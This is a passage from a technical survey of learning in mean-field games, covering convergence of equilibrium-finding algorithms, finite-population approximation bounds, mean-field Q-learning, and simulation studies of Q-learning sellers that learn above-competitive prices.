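4. Use the softmax of the totals as the next policy.

Near the even split of the two-action game, each update multiplies the deviation by 1 − ηβ/2. With β = 4, the method converges for step sizes η below 1, and ten times as much congestion lowers that limit to 0.1. Unlike the softmax updates above, the method has no smoothing bias, because the totals keep moving apart until both actions have the same payoff. If left's payoff is 1 higher, the method converges to the true equilibrium, where 62.5% choose left. Here too the best-known proof is for continuous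 time, and Guo and Laurière warn that the discrete algorithm needs its own analysis, including limits on the step size.

### Algorithms that need only weak monotonicity

Strict monotonicity rules out some natural games. In a population version of rock-paper-scissors, each player is in one of three states and earns the share of people it beats minus the share that beat it. The sum in the monotonicity condition is then exactly zero for any two distributions, so the game satisfies only weak monotonicity, which requires the sum to be at most zero rather than below zero. Weakly monotone games can have several equilibria, and simple reward-following updates can circle around them, much as gradient players do in matching pennies.

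In August 2026, Aydın and colleagues gave an algorithm for games that are weakly monotone, whose rewards change at a limited rate as the crowd changes, and whose transitions ignore the crowd. The algorithm updates the flow ρ directly, without storing a policy:

ρ ← Proj[ (1 − bₖ) ρ + bₖ ρ⁰ + aₖ r(ρ) ]

Here r(ρ) lists the reward for each state and action given the current crowd, so the last term moves people towards choices with higher rewards. Proj finds the nearest flow that obeys the transition rules. The term with the starting flow ρ⁰ is an anchor that stops the updates from circling. Its weight bₖ can be 2/(k + 2), while the step size aₖ falls as 1/√k.

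The current flow converges to an equilibrium flow, the one nearest the starting point if there are several. A measure of the remaining error falls as 1/√k, and a three-state example shows that this algorithm cannot do better in general. A similar 2025 algorithm also has a last-iterate guarantee under weak monotonicity, but without a rate, and each exact step requires solving another mean-field game.

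The constants are large. A player's possible gain is at most the error measure times the square root of twice the number of rounds. For a game with seven states, three actions and ten rounds, where a reward changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the distribution, the bound on this gain takes about 44 billion updates to fall to 0.1. The projection also takes a lot of computation. It is a quadratic program solvable in polynomial time, but the bound on the work grows with the cube of states × actions × rounds. For a 15 × 15 grid with five actions and 21 rounds, that cube is about 13 trillion.

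Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues (2026), in *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games*, avoid the projection. Their method, from November 2026, is for games in continuous time, where players minimise costs. Alongside the flow, it keeps a guess of the value of each state at each time, and it lets the flow break the transition rules temporarily. Each iteration does the following:

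1. For every state and action, compute how costly the action is compared with what the value guess implies.
2. Multiply the share of people taking the action by an exponential factor that is smaller for costlier actions.
3. Change the value guess according to where the flow breaks the transition rules.
4. Treat the result as a trial, recompute the costs and violations there, and apply the corresponding update from the original position.

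The trial step plays the same role as in the extragradient method for zero-sum games. No step requires solving a decision problem. The guarantee covers the average flow, which may slightly violate the constraints. In games with finitely many states, Bayraktar and colleagues repair this flow by keeping its action probabilities and recomputing how the population moves. After K iterations, a player can gain at most on the order of 1/√K by deviating, so halving this bound takes four times as many iterations.

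Both methods still require transitions that don't depend on the population distribution, so neither guarantee covers a traffic jam that slows everyone down or an epidemic in which the risk of infection depends on how many people are ill.

### Games with a potential

Some games that reward herding also have guarantees because, like finite potential games, they have a potential, a single function that tracks the players' incentives. In the mean-field version, its derivative with respect to the share of players who are in a given state and take a given action equals the part of the reward that depends on the crowd. In the two-action game with congestion, the potential is −2p² − 2(1 − p)², which is highest at the even split. With herding the signs reverse, so the potential is lowest at the even split and highest at the two one-sided equilibria.

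Fictitious play then becomes the Frank–Wolfe method from optimisation, used to increase the potential. At every update, the best response is the flow that maximises the linear approximation of the potential at the current average flow, and the average moves part of the way towards it.

In *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games*, Meynard (2026) studies a version for continuous time and space in which players average their past actions instead of past distributions. This version converges to the set of equilibria in a wide class of potential games, even without aversion to crowds. The class includes games where a player's cost depends on other players' actions as well as their positions, and games where random shocks affect all players at once. Costs must be convex in a player's own position and action, and the theorem doesn't give a convergence rate.

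Meynard also considers a central planner who tries to minimise the potential by gradient descent. The planner ends up at an equilibrium of the game, but not necessarily at the lowest point of the potential.

### Minimising an optimality gap

The last approach does not need contraction, monotonicity or a potential to describe the equilibria. Mean-Field Occupation Measure Optimization, or MF-OMO, turns the two equilibrium conditions into one quantity to minimise. Its unknowns are the flow ν, a value for each state and round, and a shortfall for each action, meaning how much worse the action is than the state's value. The shortfalls cannot be negative. The objective adds up three penalties:

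- the squared amount by which the flow breaks the transition rules or starts from the wrong distribution;
- the squared amount by which the values and shortfalls fail to satisfy the Bellman equation;
- the total shortfall of the actions that people take, weighted by how many people take them.

The objective is zero exactly at an equilibrium. It resembles Filar and Vrieze's optimisation problem for stochastic games, and gradient descent can likewise get stuck in a local minimum. Guo and Laurière describe a guarantee that exploitability tends to zero if descent starts close enough to an equilibrium and rewards and transitions are smooth functions of the distribution. If the equilibrium is also isolated, the flow converges to it. Aydın and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how close the start must be, and that the theorem gives no convergence rate.

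If rewards are linear in the distribution and transitions do not depend on it, the same formulation can find every equilibrium. For each state, action and round, either nobody takes the action or its shortfall is zero. Choosing one of these alternatives for every combination of state, action and round leaves only linear equations and inequalities. In the two-action game with herding, the case where only left is used gives an equilibrium, since left yields a reward of 4 and right yields 0. The case where only right is used gives another, and the case where both are used gives the even split. With congestion, the first two cases fail because the unused action yields a higher reward. The number of cases doubles with each additional combination of state, action and round, so a game with five states, five actions and eleven rounds has 2²⁷⁵ cases.

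### A concert, an epidemic and a herd

In their November 2026 monograph, Guo and Laurière compare these algorithms on several models. The first is a concert room on a 15 × 15 grid with walls. The crowd starts in twenty cells and makes twenty moves. Players want to be close to two points on the bottom wall but dislike moving and crowding. The crowding penalty is c times the logarithm of the share of people in the player's cell. In half of the tests, each move has a 50% chance of an additional random displacement.

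Seven kinds of algorithm ran for 1,000 updates each. The table shows the lowest final exploitabilities. For scale, a player between the two points gains about 2.7 per round by standing one cell closer to the bottom wall.

| Crowding penalty c | Random displacement | Lowest exploitability | Other good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | mirror descent, η = 0.1: 0.0077 | – |
| 1 | yes | mirror descent, η = 0.1: 0.00075 | – |
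| 10 | no | softmax fictitious play: 0.53 | mirror descent, η = 0.01: 0.66 |
| 10 | yes | fictitious play: 0.17 | softmax fictitious play: 0.46; mirror descent, η = 0.01: 0.48 |

With weak congestion, plain and softmax fixed-point iteration kept oscillating at high exploitability, as they do in the two-action game. Damped iteration with a weight of 0.01 improved slowly, and without random displacement it eventually oscillated too. Mirror descent with η = 0.1 was by far the best method in the weak-congestion tests but remained highly exploitable in the strong-congestion tests, where η = 0.01 worked, as expected from the two-action game. The reward for avoiding crowds satisfies the monotonicity condition in every test, so monotonicity alone does not ensure a good result after 1,000 updates.

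In a 7 × 7 maze where everyone starts in the same cell, mirror descent with η = 0.1 was again the best. Its exploitability was 0.045 without random displacement and 0.000095 with it. Random displacement spreads people out whatever they choose, which probably makes the crowd less sensitive to changes in policy.

People in the epidemic model are either healthy or infected, and in each round they choose whether to go out or keep their distance. Distancing and being infected both lower a person's reward. A healthy person who goes out catches the disease with a probability proportional to the infected share, and infected people recover at a fixed rate. Transitions therefore depend on the infected share, and monotonicity does not hold.

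Guo and Laurière ran MF-OMO and rival methods, including fictitious play and mirror descent, for similar total times on two epidemic games. In the 50-round game, only MF-OMO with the Adam optimiser, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes, brought exploitability below 1% of its starting value. In the 100-round game, MF-OMO did so with Adam and two other gradient methods, but none of the rivals did. All the methods started from the same uniform policy, so these runs don't show how much MF-OMO depends on its starting point.

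A third model tests whether MF-OMO converges to the equilibrium it starts near. Animals choose among five places and are safest with the herd. Three places are equally good and better than the other two, so there are at least three equilibria, each with the whole herd in one of the good places. The experiment ran MF-OMO from 20 random starting flows within a given distance of each equilibrium, and the table shows how often it converged to that equilibrium.

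| Distance of start | Equilibrium 1 | Equilibrium 2 | Equilibrium 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 45% | 25% |

In these runs, MF-OMO reliably found an equilibrium but not a particular one. At most one run in each group of 20 failed to come close to some equilibrium within 400 iterations. But even when runs started only 0.05 from an equilibrium, about 30% ended elsewhere. When they started 1.0 away, an average of 37% reached that equilibrium, little better than the 33% expected by chance.

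### Random games

Researchers had mostly tested each algorithm on their own examples, and results on a few hand-made models may not hold for others. Magnino and colleagues built a common benchmark for stationary games, which go on forever with discounted rewards. An equilibrium in these games is a policy together with a distribution that stays the same between rounds. The benchmark includes hand-made games of each type and a generator of random games. All the main tests compute best responses and values exactly from the known rules.

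They also introduced MF-PSO, which minimises exploitability. It keeps a swarm of 200 candidate policies, measures the exploitability of each, and moves every candidate towards its own best position so far and the best position of the swarm. It does not need monotonicity or any other condition, but it has no guarantee.

In the random games, the crowd affects both transitions and rewards through a random term that is either added to the basic value or multiplied by it. The table shows the average final exploitability over ten games of each kind.

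| Algorithm | 5 states; added to transitions, multiplies rewards | 5 states; multiplies both | 25 states; added to both | 25 states; multiplies transitions, added to rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.00095 | 0.00021 |
| Damped iteration | 1.45 | 0.040 | 0.00085 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.00033 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
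| MF-PSO | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

Plain fixed-point iteration, the method with the weakest theoretical prospects, nearly solved the larger games. Contraction is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and it is enough that the best response does not change near the equilibrium. The larger games may also be easier than their size suggests, because the crowd's effect on a reward is a population-weighted average of random numbers, and with 25 states those numbers largely cancel out if the population is spread widely. In the first column, the standard deviation for fixed-point iteration is 3.3, twice the average, so a few difficult games probably account for most of the error.

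MF-PSO was best on the hardest small games but worst on the large ones, because the swarm has to search a space that grows with the number of states and actions. In a test with 400 states, fixed-point iteration, its damped version and fictitious play all had an average exploitability below 0.001, while MF-PSO's was about 5.3. MF-PSO took 432 seconds, and the others took between 173 and 274.

Mirror descent did poorly on the random games but often did well on the hand-made ones, particularly rock-paper-scissors, and its results depended heavily on the step size. Fictitious play was more robust and converged even in games without monotonicity, where no theorem guarantees convergence. Magnino and colleagues recommend trying plain fixed-point iteration first, because a game that it solves in a few steps doesn't need a more sophisticated method.

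Algorithms that reached low exploitability could still find different equilibria. In one hand-made game, players on a line of seven positions like company and want to be near one of two beach bars. The game has two equilibria, each with the whole population at one bar, and mirror descent and MF-PSO found different ones. In another game, players try to reach the corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but a crowded cell blocks anyone trying to enter it. At the equilibrium the algorithms found, nobody moves. Its exploitability is low because no single player can get through the crowd, although everyone would rather be in the corner.

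## How well mean-field methods serve finite groups

A mean-field equilibrium is defined for an infinite population. To apply it to a finite group, such as 50 drivers or 10,000 traders, a designer gives each player the equilibrium policy, which depends only on the time and the player's own state. If no player can then gain more than ε by switching policies, the players are at an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of the finite game.

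### Where the error comes from

A finite group differs from an infinite one in two ways. Each player makes up 1/N of the crowd, so its own choices change the distribution slightly. The distribution also fluctuates, because N random choices rarely produce exactly the expected shares.

Suppose players choose between a wide road and a narrow one. The wide road always gives a payoff of 0. The narrow road gives 0 if at most half of the players take it, and −4(p − ½) if a larger share p does. In an infinite population, everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium, since half the players then take each road and both roads give 0. With 100 players, the share on the narrow road typically differs from one half by about five percentage points, so the road is sometimes overcrowded. A player who always takes the wide road instead of tossing the coin avoids the losses from overcrowding and gains about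 0.045 on average. With 10,000 players, the share typically differs by only about half a point, and the gain is about 0.004. Multiplying the number of players N by 100 cuts the gain to about a tenth, as expected for an error of order 1/√N.

The error is smaller if rewards are linear in the shares, because random fluctuations in the shares then cancel out on average. In the two-action congestion game where left gives an extra reward of 1 and 62.5% of the population choose it, a player in a group of N could gain only 0.375/N by deviating, or about 0.004 with 100 players.

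The general argument has three steps:

1. If transitions don't depend on the crowd, the players move independently of one another, so their actual shares differ from the predicted flow by an amount of order 1/√N.
2. If rewards change at a limited rate as the crowd changes, any policy earns nearly the same in the finite game as against the predicted flow. The difference is again of order 1/√N.
3. Against the predicted flow, no policy beats the equilibrium policy. In the finite game, a deviating player can therefore gain at most twice the difference from step 2.

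Guo and Laurière prove a version of this that assumes only that rewards are continuous. They show that the error vanishes as N grows, but not how fast. Their theorem considers only deviations to policies that depend on time and the player's own state.

Equilibria of finite games do not always approach mean-field equilibria as the group grows, and Guo and Laurière cite counterexamples. One reason is that threats can work in a small group but not in an infinite population. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small group can sustain cooperation if everyone starts defecting as soon as one player does. In an infinite population, one defector leaves the distribution unchanged, so nobody can react to it.

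### When the crowd amplifies small errors

The first step above assumes that transitions ignore the crowd. If they don't, a random imbalance in one round affects where everybody goes next. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, measure this effect with a number L, the largest factor by which one round can stretch the distance between two population distributions. In a game of H rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound a player's possible gain by a constant times

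H² (L^H − 1) / [ (L − 1) √N ]

or H³/√N if L = 1. With 20 rounds and L = 1, the bound falls below 1 at 64 million players, leaving out the constant. With L = 2, it takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ players.

This exponential growth occurs in some games and is not just an artifact of the proof. Yardim, Goldman and He construct a game with six states and two actions in which half of the population starts on the left and half on the right. Every second round, each player moves to one side at random, with probabilities that exaggerate the current imbalance. A split of 51 to 49 becomes about 55 to 45, then 75 to 25, and then everyone is on the same side. In an infinite population the split stays exactly even, and the only equilibrium policy is to choose between the two actions at random.

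In a finite group the split is never exactly even for long. With a million players, the first imbalance is about 0.05 percentage points, and it grows until everyone is on one side after about ten rounds. With a billion players, this takes only about four more rounds. From then on, a player who keeps to the mean-field policy earns less than the best alternative would, by a fixed average amount per round. The possible gain from deviating is therefore proportional to the number of rounds H unless the number of players N is at least of order 2^H, which is about a billion for 30 rounds. The finite game does have a good solution. The proof suggests that under another policy, which is the same in every round, players can gain at most order (log N)/H per round by deviating.

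Stationary games behave similarly. The table summarises the results, without constants.

| Game | Effect of the crowd on transitions | Possible gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| H rounds | none | at most H³/√N |
| H rounds | stretches differences (L > 1) | in some games, proportional to H unless N is of order 2^H |
| Stationary | never stretches differences | at most 1/[(1 − γ)³ √N] |
| Stationary | may stretch differences | in some games, at least N^(−log₂(1/γ)) |

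The last row applies to discount factors above about 0.71. At 0.9, halving that lower bound takes about 96 times as many players, compared with four times for an error of order 1/√N. At 0.99, it takes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many. A large population therefore does not by itself justify a mean-field model of traffic or an epidemic. Small imbalances must also die out in the model, or the game must be short.

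### What the approximation saves

In the road-network timing comparison reported earlier, a mean-field method made 20 updates about 1,600 times as fast as a finite-player method did with 50 drivers. The mean-field method was online mirror descent, and the finite-player method was a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that samples possible plays of the game. Guo and Laurière ran each method three times at each of ten group sizes from 2 to 50, on a network based on the Braess paradox, in which adding a road can make every driver's journey longer.

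The timings measure how long an update takes, not how long each method needs to reach a given exploitability. Guo and Laurière also kept the road capacities fixed, so larger groups faced heavier traffic, and some drivers could not finish their journeys in time.

It is also uncertain how well a mean-field policy would work for 50 drivers on this network. Congestion determines how long a driver stays on a road, so transitions depend on the other drivers, and Guo and Laurière's approximation theorem doesn't apply. The result of Yardim, Goldman and He allows such transitions but requires them to change gradually as the distribution of drivers changes. Here they can jump, because the model truncates travel times to whole rounds and one more car on a road can add a round to everyone's travel time there.

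The approximation also doesn't make every game easy to solve. The result that finding a mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general comes from Yardim, Goldman and He. Their simplest construction turns any two-player one-shot game into a mean-field game with two rounds:

1. Half of the population starts as "player 1" and the other half as "player 2".
2. In the first round, each member chooses one of its player's actions and moves to a state that represents it.
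3. In the second round, each member earns the expected payoff of its action against the distribution of actions in the other half.

The shares within each half act as a mixed strategy, so a mean-field equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finding a mean-field equilibrium can therefore be hard even when the transitions ignore the crowd and the rewards are linear in the distribution. This result applies when the required accuracy is part of the input. With more complicated rewards, the problem is hard even when the tolerance is a fixed constant divided by the number of states.

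Part of solving a stationary game is finding a population distribution that stays the same from one round to the next. When transitions depend on that distribution, this task is PPAD-complete even if everyone's policy is fixed. The shares of the population in different states can represent the values in a circuit, and the transition probabilities can act as its gates, so finding a stable distribution means finding consistent values for the circuit.

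Aydın and colleagues avoid the hardness by also requiring weak monotonicity. In their comparison of eleven methods, every earlier method with an explicit convergence rate either assumed a contraction or solved a smoothed version of the game.

### Learning from one population's own play

Most mean-field algorithms also need a simulator that can set the population to any distribution. A city that wants to learn from its real traffic cannot place thousands of drivers in chosen positions before each trial. *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that avoids this requirement. Its N agents learn a stationary equilibrium from one continuing run, and the algorithm controls only their policies.

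Each agent starts with the most random policy and repeats two stages:

1. **Evaluate.** The agent keeps its policy fixed and estimates its Q-values from its own experience. After taking action a in state s and then action a′ in state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards the reward, plus a bonus h for random play, plus γQ(s′, a′). It waits several rounds between updates, so that the population can settle.
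2. **Improve.** In every state, the agent replaces its policy π(s) with the probabilities u that maximise Σₐ u(a) q(s, a) + h(u) − ‖u − π(s)‖²/(2η), where q is the estimated value of each action.

The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a larger step size η allows bigger changes. As in the phase-based Q-learning of Arslan and Yüksel, no agent changes its policy during the first stage, so each one faces a fixed environment while it learns. The agents also never have to compute a best response.

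In the centralised version, all agents share one policy, which the algorithm updates from a single agent's experience. It needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the policy error down to ε plus an unavoidable term of order 1/√N. In the independent version, each agent uses only its own states, actions and rewards, and the agents agree beforehand on the number of repetitions. Random differences in experience make their policies diverge, but the theory describes a population with a single policy, so the agents must evaluate for longer. This raises the number of rounds to order 1/ε^(2+a), where a depends on the game and is zero if rewards and transitions are smooth enough.

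Two earlier methods illustrate the improvement. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi's Q-learning must be able to sample from any population distribution. A method by Zaman and colleagues learns from a single path but still controls the distribution. The last column is for a game with five actions.

| Method | Control over the population | Samples for error ε | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
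| Anahtarci and colleagues | any distribution on request | 1/ε^(4 × actions) | about 1 million times |
| Zaman and colleagues | sets the distribution during the run | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| Yardim and colleagues, centralised | policies only | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Yardim and colleagues, independent | policies only | 1/ε^(2+a) | at least 4 times |

These savings come with strong assumptions. The population must settle into a unique distribution under every policy, and Yardim and colleagues guarantee this by requiring

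K_μ + K_s/2 + K_a/2 < 1

where the three numbers measure how much the distribution of a player's next state can change with the crowd, the player's current state and the player's action. K_s and K_a reach their maximum of 2 when two states or two actions lead to entirely different places. In the concert room from the previous section, players at opposite ends cannot reach the same cell in one round, so K_s/2 is already 1 and the condition fails. It holds only in games where a player's next state is largely random.

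The bonus h must also be large enough to make the updates a contraction. The agents therefore approach the equilibrium of a smoothed game, and a bias remains however long they learn. Under the smoothed policies, the agents must keep trying every action, and each agent must have some minimum chance of being in any state after a fixed number of rounds.

Other methods relax some of these requirements. For games without states, Yardim, Cayci and He proved in 2023 that players can learn from about 1/ε² samples if rewards are monotone. *MF-OML* (2024) also uses monotonicity, but learns online in games with states. A 2022 independent learning method by Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel converges only in the limit, and to a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each player's policy is optimal according to its own, possibly mistaken, estimates.

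### Mean-field Q-learning

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to a game that has a finite number of agents from the start, with each agent averaging only over its neighbours. *A Selective Overview of Theories and Algorithms* (2019), a survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning, describes the method as a modified Nash-Q that uses the average of the other agents' actions instead of the full list.

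Agent j keeps a table Qⱼ(s, a, ā), where a is its own action and ā lists the share of its neighbours taking each action. It does the following in each round:

1. It chooses an action with a softmax of its Q-values, given the neighbours' previous average action.
2. It observes its reward r, the neighbours' new average ā and the next state s′.
3. It updates one entry: Qⱼ(s, a, ā) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, a, ā) + α [ r + γ vⱼ(s′) ].

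Here vⱼ(s′) is the agent's expected Q-value in s′ under its own softmax policy and its neighbours' current policies. No agent has to solve a stage game.

A mean-action table takes much less memory than a Nash-Q table. With ten players and five actions each, the nine other players can produce only 715 different average actions, so the mean-action table has 3,575 entries per state, compared with 9.8 million in the Nash-Q table.

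The justification has two parts. The first is to treat an agent's Q-value as an average of pairwise terms, one for each of its n neighbours:

Qⱼ(s, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ (1/n) Σₖ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ)

The second approximation replaces each neighbour's action aₖ with the average action ā. Each action is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1, and ā is the average of these lists over the neighbours. When each term is expanded around ā, the first-order corrections are proportional to aₖ − ā, so they add up to zero over the neighbours. Only second-order terms remain, and they are small if the Q-function is nearly linear in the neighbours' actions.

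An average does not show which neighbour did what. A driver faces a different danger when the car ahead brakes than when the car behind does, but the average is the same because one of two neighbours is braking in each case.

Yang and colleagues prove that the Q-tables converge to Nash Q-values under conditions taken largely from Nash-Q. The agents must keep trying every action while their policies become greedy in the limit, and the stage games that arise during learning must have an equilibrium that is a global optimum or a saddle point. Yang and colleagues concede that the condition on stage games is strong, and report that learning also converged without it.

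The objections of Bowling and of Shoham and colleagues to this condition apply here too, and the condition is even less plausible in large groups with mixed interests. In a battle between two armies, an equilibrium is not a global optimum for a soldier, who would do better if the enemy stopped fighting. It is usually not a saddle point either, because a soldier is worse off when comrades desert. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this kind of game, which was used in one of the three experiments.

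The other two experiments suit the method better. In the Gaussian squeeze, many agents each choose a number and share a reward that is highest when the total is close to a target. The average action determines the total, and the shared reward guarantees a global optimum. The Ising model, from physics, is a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Yang and colleagues treated each spin as an agent that earns more when it agrees with its neighbours. Below a critical temperature the learners mostly aligned, and above it they stayed disordered, much as in a standard physics simulation. This was the first solution of the Ising model by a learner that was not given the model's rules. But a spin's reward depends on its neighbours only through their average, so the experiment doesn't test how the method performs when the average omits relevant information.

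In the battle game, two armies of 64 agents fought on a grid. Armies trained with mean-field Q-learning won most of their battles against armies trained with other methods, including independent Q-learning. This shows that information about the neighbours' average action is useful. As in Littman's soccer experiment, however, one can infer little from these wins about how far the learned policies are from equilibrium.

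### Groups whose members differ

Real groups often break the assumption that all players are alike. They may include lorries as well as cars, or one firm that is much larger than the rest.

If the players fall into a few types, the type can become part of the state. A lorry driver's state then records both the driver's position and the vehicle type, and all players formally follow the same rules. The hardness construction uses this method for its "player 1" and "player 2" halves. However, the number of states grows with the number of types, and behaviour within a small type fluctuates more. If 1,000 players each toss a coin, the share of heads typically differs from one half by 1.6 percentage points. Within a type of 100 players it differs by 5, so the finite-group error is larger if rewards depend on what one type does.

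Subramanian, Poupart, Taylor and Hegde made a similar change to mean-field Q-learning in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent keeps a separate average action for each type of neighbour, so an agent in a battle can distinguish its allies' actions from its enemies'. The paper also covers games in which agents have to infer the types from behaviour.

Guo and Laurière list several models for differences that a few types cannot capture:

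- **Graphon games** describe large networks. Each player responds to a weighted average of the population, and the weights depend on the player's place in the network.
- **Major-minor games** combine a crowd with a player, such as a dominant firm, whose actions affect everyone noticeably.
- **Stackelberg games** have a leader, such as a regulator, who chooses a policy first and anticipates how the crowd will respond.

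The α-potential games described earlier offer another approach, which measures these differences instead of modelling them. Finite size, variation among players and one-sided influences all add to α. If a planner chooses policies that maximise the approximate potential, no player can gain more than α by deviating. If the policies fall short of the maximum, the shortfall is added to that bound. Guo and Laurière report recent results in which α shrinks to zero as the group grows, and the finite games approach a mean-field game with an exact potential.

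## Evidence from pricing simulations and neural-network agents

Most convergence theorems for independent learners rely on special features of the game, such as exactly opposed interests or a common potential, that price competition between two firms generally lacks. Economists have extensively simulated Q-learners in this setting. Neural networks trained by self-play provide a second body of evidence. Their games are often zero-sum but far larger than those the theorems for tabular learning cover.

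### Two sellers who remember last period's prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of similar products. Each period, both choose one of 15 prices. A cheaper product attracts more customers, but never all of them. Each unit costs 1 to make. In the one-shot equilibrium both sellers charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so a seller can punish a price cut even with a stationary policy. There are 225 states, and each seller's Q-table has 3,375 entries.

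The sellers are independent Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95. In the main experiment the step size stays at 0.15, and the probability of trying a random price falls as e^(−βt) with β = 0.000004. Each seller therefore makes about 250,000 random choices in total. Q-learning's convergence theorem requires shrinking step sizes and exploration that never ends, so it would not apply even if the rival's strategy were fixed.

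A run ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs ended this way, after 400,000 to several million periods. A typical run lasted 850,000 periods, which would take eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes, although profits started to rise much earlier. Across 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration rate, with 1,000 runs each, the sellers earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn over the one-shot equilibrium. In the main experiment they earned 85%.

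To check for equilibrium, Calvano and colleagues froze the final policies, computed each seller's Q-values against the rival's policy, and looked for better replies in the states that play reached.

| Final prices | Share of runs | Both sellers at a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64% | 67% |
| Cycle of two periods | 24% | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 2.5% |
| All runs | 100% | 50.5% |

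Sellers that were not playing a best response usually lost little, and the average loss over all runs was 0.2%. The policies very rarely formed an equilibrium from every state.

Profits fell in more complicated markets, to 64% of the possible gain with three sellers and 56% with four. When an extra seller entered and left at random, profits were below 60% of the possible gain, and fewer than 10% of runs ended at an equilibrium.

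### Does punishment keep the prices high?

Calvano and colleagues argue that the sellers learned to punish price cuts. After training, the researchers forced one seller to undercut its rival for one period and then let both follow their learned policies. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of runs, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it. Sellers that put little weight on future profits, and so had less to lose from punishment, also priced more competitively. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and rounding to the price grid could explain about 12 points of that.

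Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. The sellers' average price was 1.775, two thirds of the way from the one-shot price to the monopoly price. In this model, that price gives them about 86% of the extra monopoly profit, so the main result holds up. The paper also confirmed that a one-period price cut is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But several other tests cast doubt on the explanation.

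First, they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, much as it did after an undercut. A rule that punishes any departure from the usual prices could produce this response, so the test is not decisive. They then followed the frozen policies from all 225 states. In 914 pairs, every state led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so the return to high prices would follow any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their runs and interpreted it as a robust way of restarting cooperation. Finally, they matched each trained seller with a scripted rival that charged a high price until undercut and the one-shot price forever after. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.

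The most important test is whether the learned policies form an equilibrium. With the rival's policy frozen, a seller faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved exactly. The best policy earned 17.5% more than the learned one on average, and both sellers were already playing a best response in only one of 1,024 pairs. At the average price, undercutting a rival that never reacted would raise profit by only about 10%, so the best policies probably steer the rival into states where it charges even more.

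This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's claim of "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier check considered only single changes of action, in states on the usual path, after which the seller returned to its learned policy. That check can miss a profitable multi-step plan. The lemma of Deng and colleagues rules out such plans only if no single change is profitable in any state, including those reached by deviating. With a discount factor of 0.95, small gains in those states can also add up over about twenty periods. However, Calvano and colleagues describe their check as a comparison with best responses to the rival's policy, which sounds like a full test.

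The replication also trained differently, stopping after two million steps and restarting play from random prices every 10,000 steps. In five pairs trained under the original rules, the possible gain was still 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to say how often the original runs reached an equilibrium. On the evidence so far, the sellers reliably learn high prices and usually learn policies that make a brief price cut unprofitable, but it is doubtful that those policies are best responses to each other.

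The policies also work only with the partner a seller trained with, because each pair settles on its own convention, as in the fruit-naming game. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time because the sellers kept learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off, and prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price.

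### Other pricing algorithms

Tabular Q-learning learns slowly, and its results depend on how much it explores. With a grid of 100 prices, each seller's table has a million entries. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% in this case. In the replication, prices rose only 24% of the way to the monopoly level, for a profit gain of about 37%. But the replication ran for two million steps, about two per entry, so its learners had hardly any data.

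*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, which depends on rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, in which the learners fail to find a profitable price cut. The paper proves that Q-learning sellers who explore for a limited time can lock in prices above the competitive level, and it gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three known ingredients of spurious collusion: sellers explore little, update only the price they have just charged, and often choose the same price as each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports that Q-learners who explore enough do not collude, and finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

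*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites a proof that some simpler algorithms, which favour the prices with the best average past profit, reach a Nash equilibrium in repeated price competition. It also shows that sellers can end up charging too much without acting strategically. Under certain conditions, this happens when they estimate demand with a wrong model after a single phase of experiments. The paper describes two related studies in which sellers who keep making independent random price changes return to the equilibrium.

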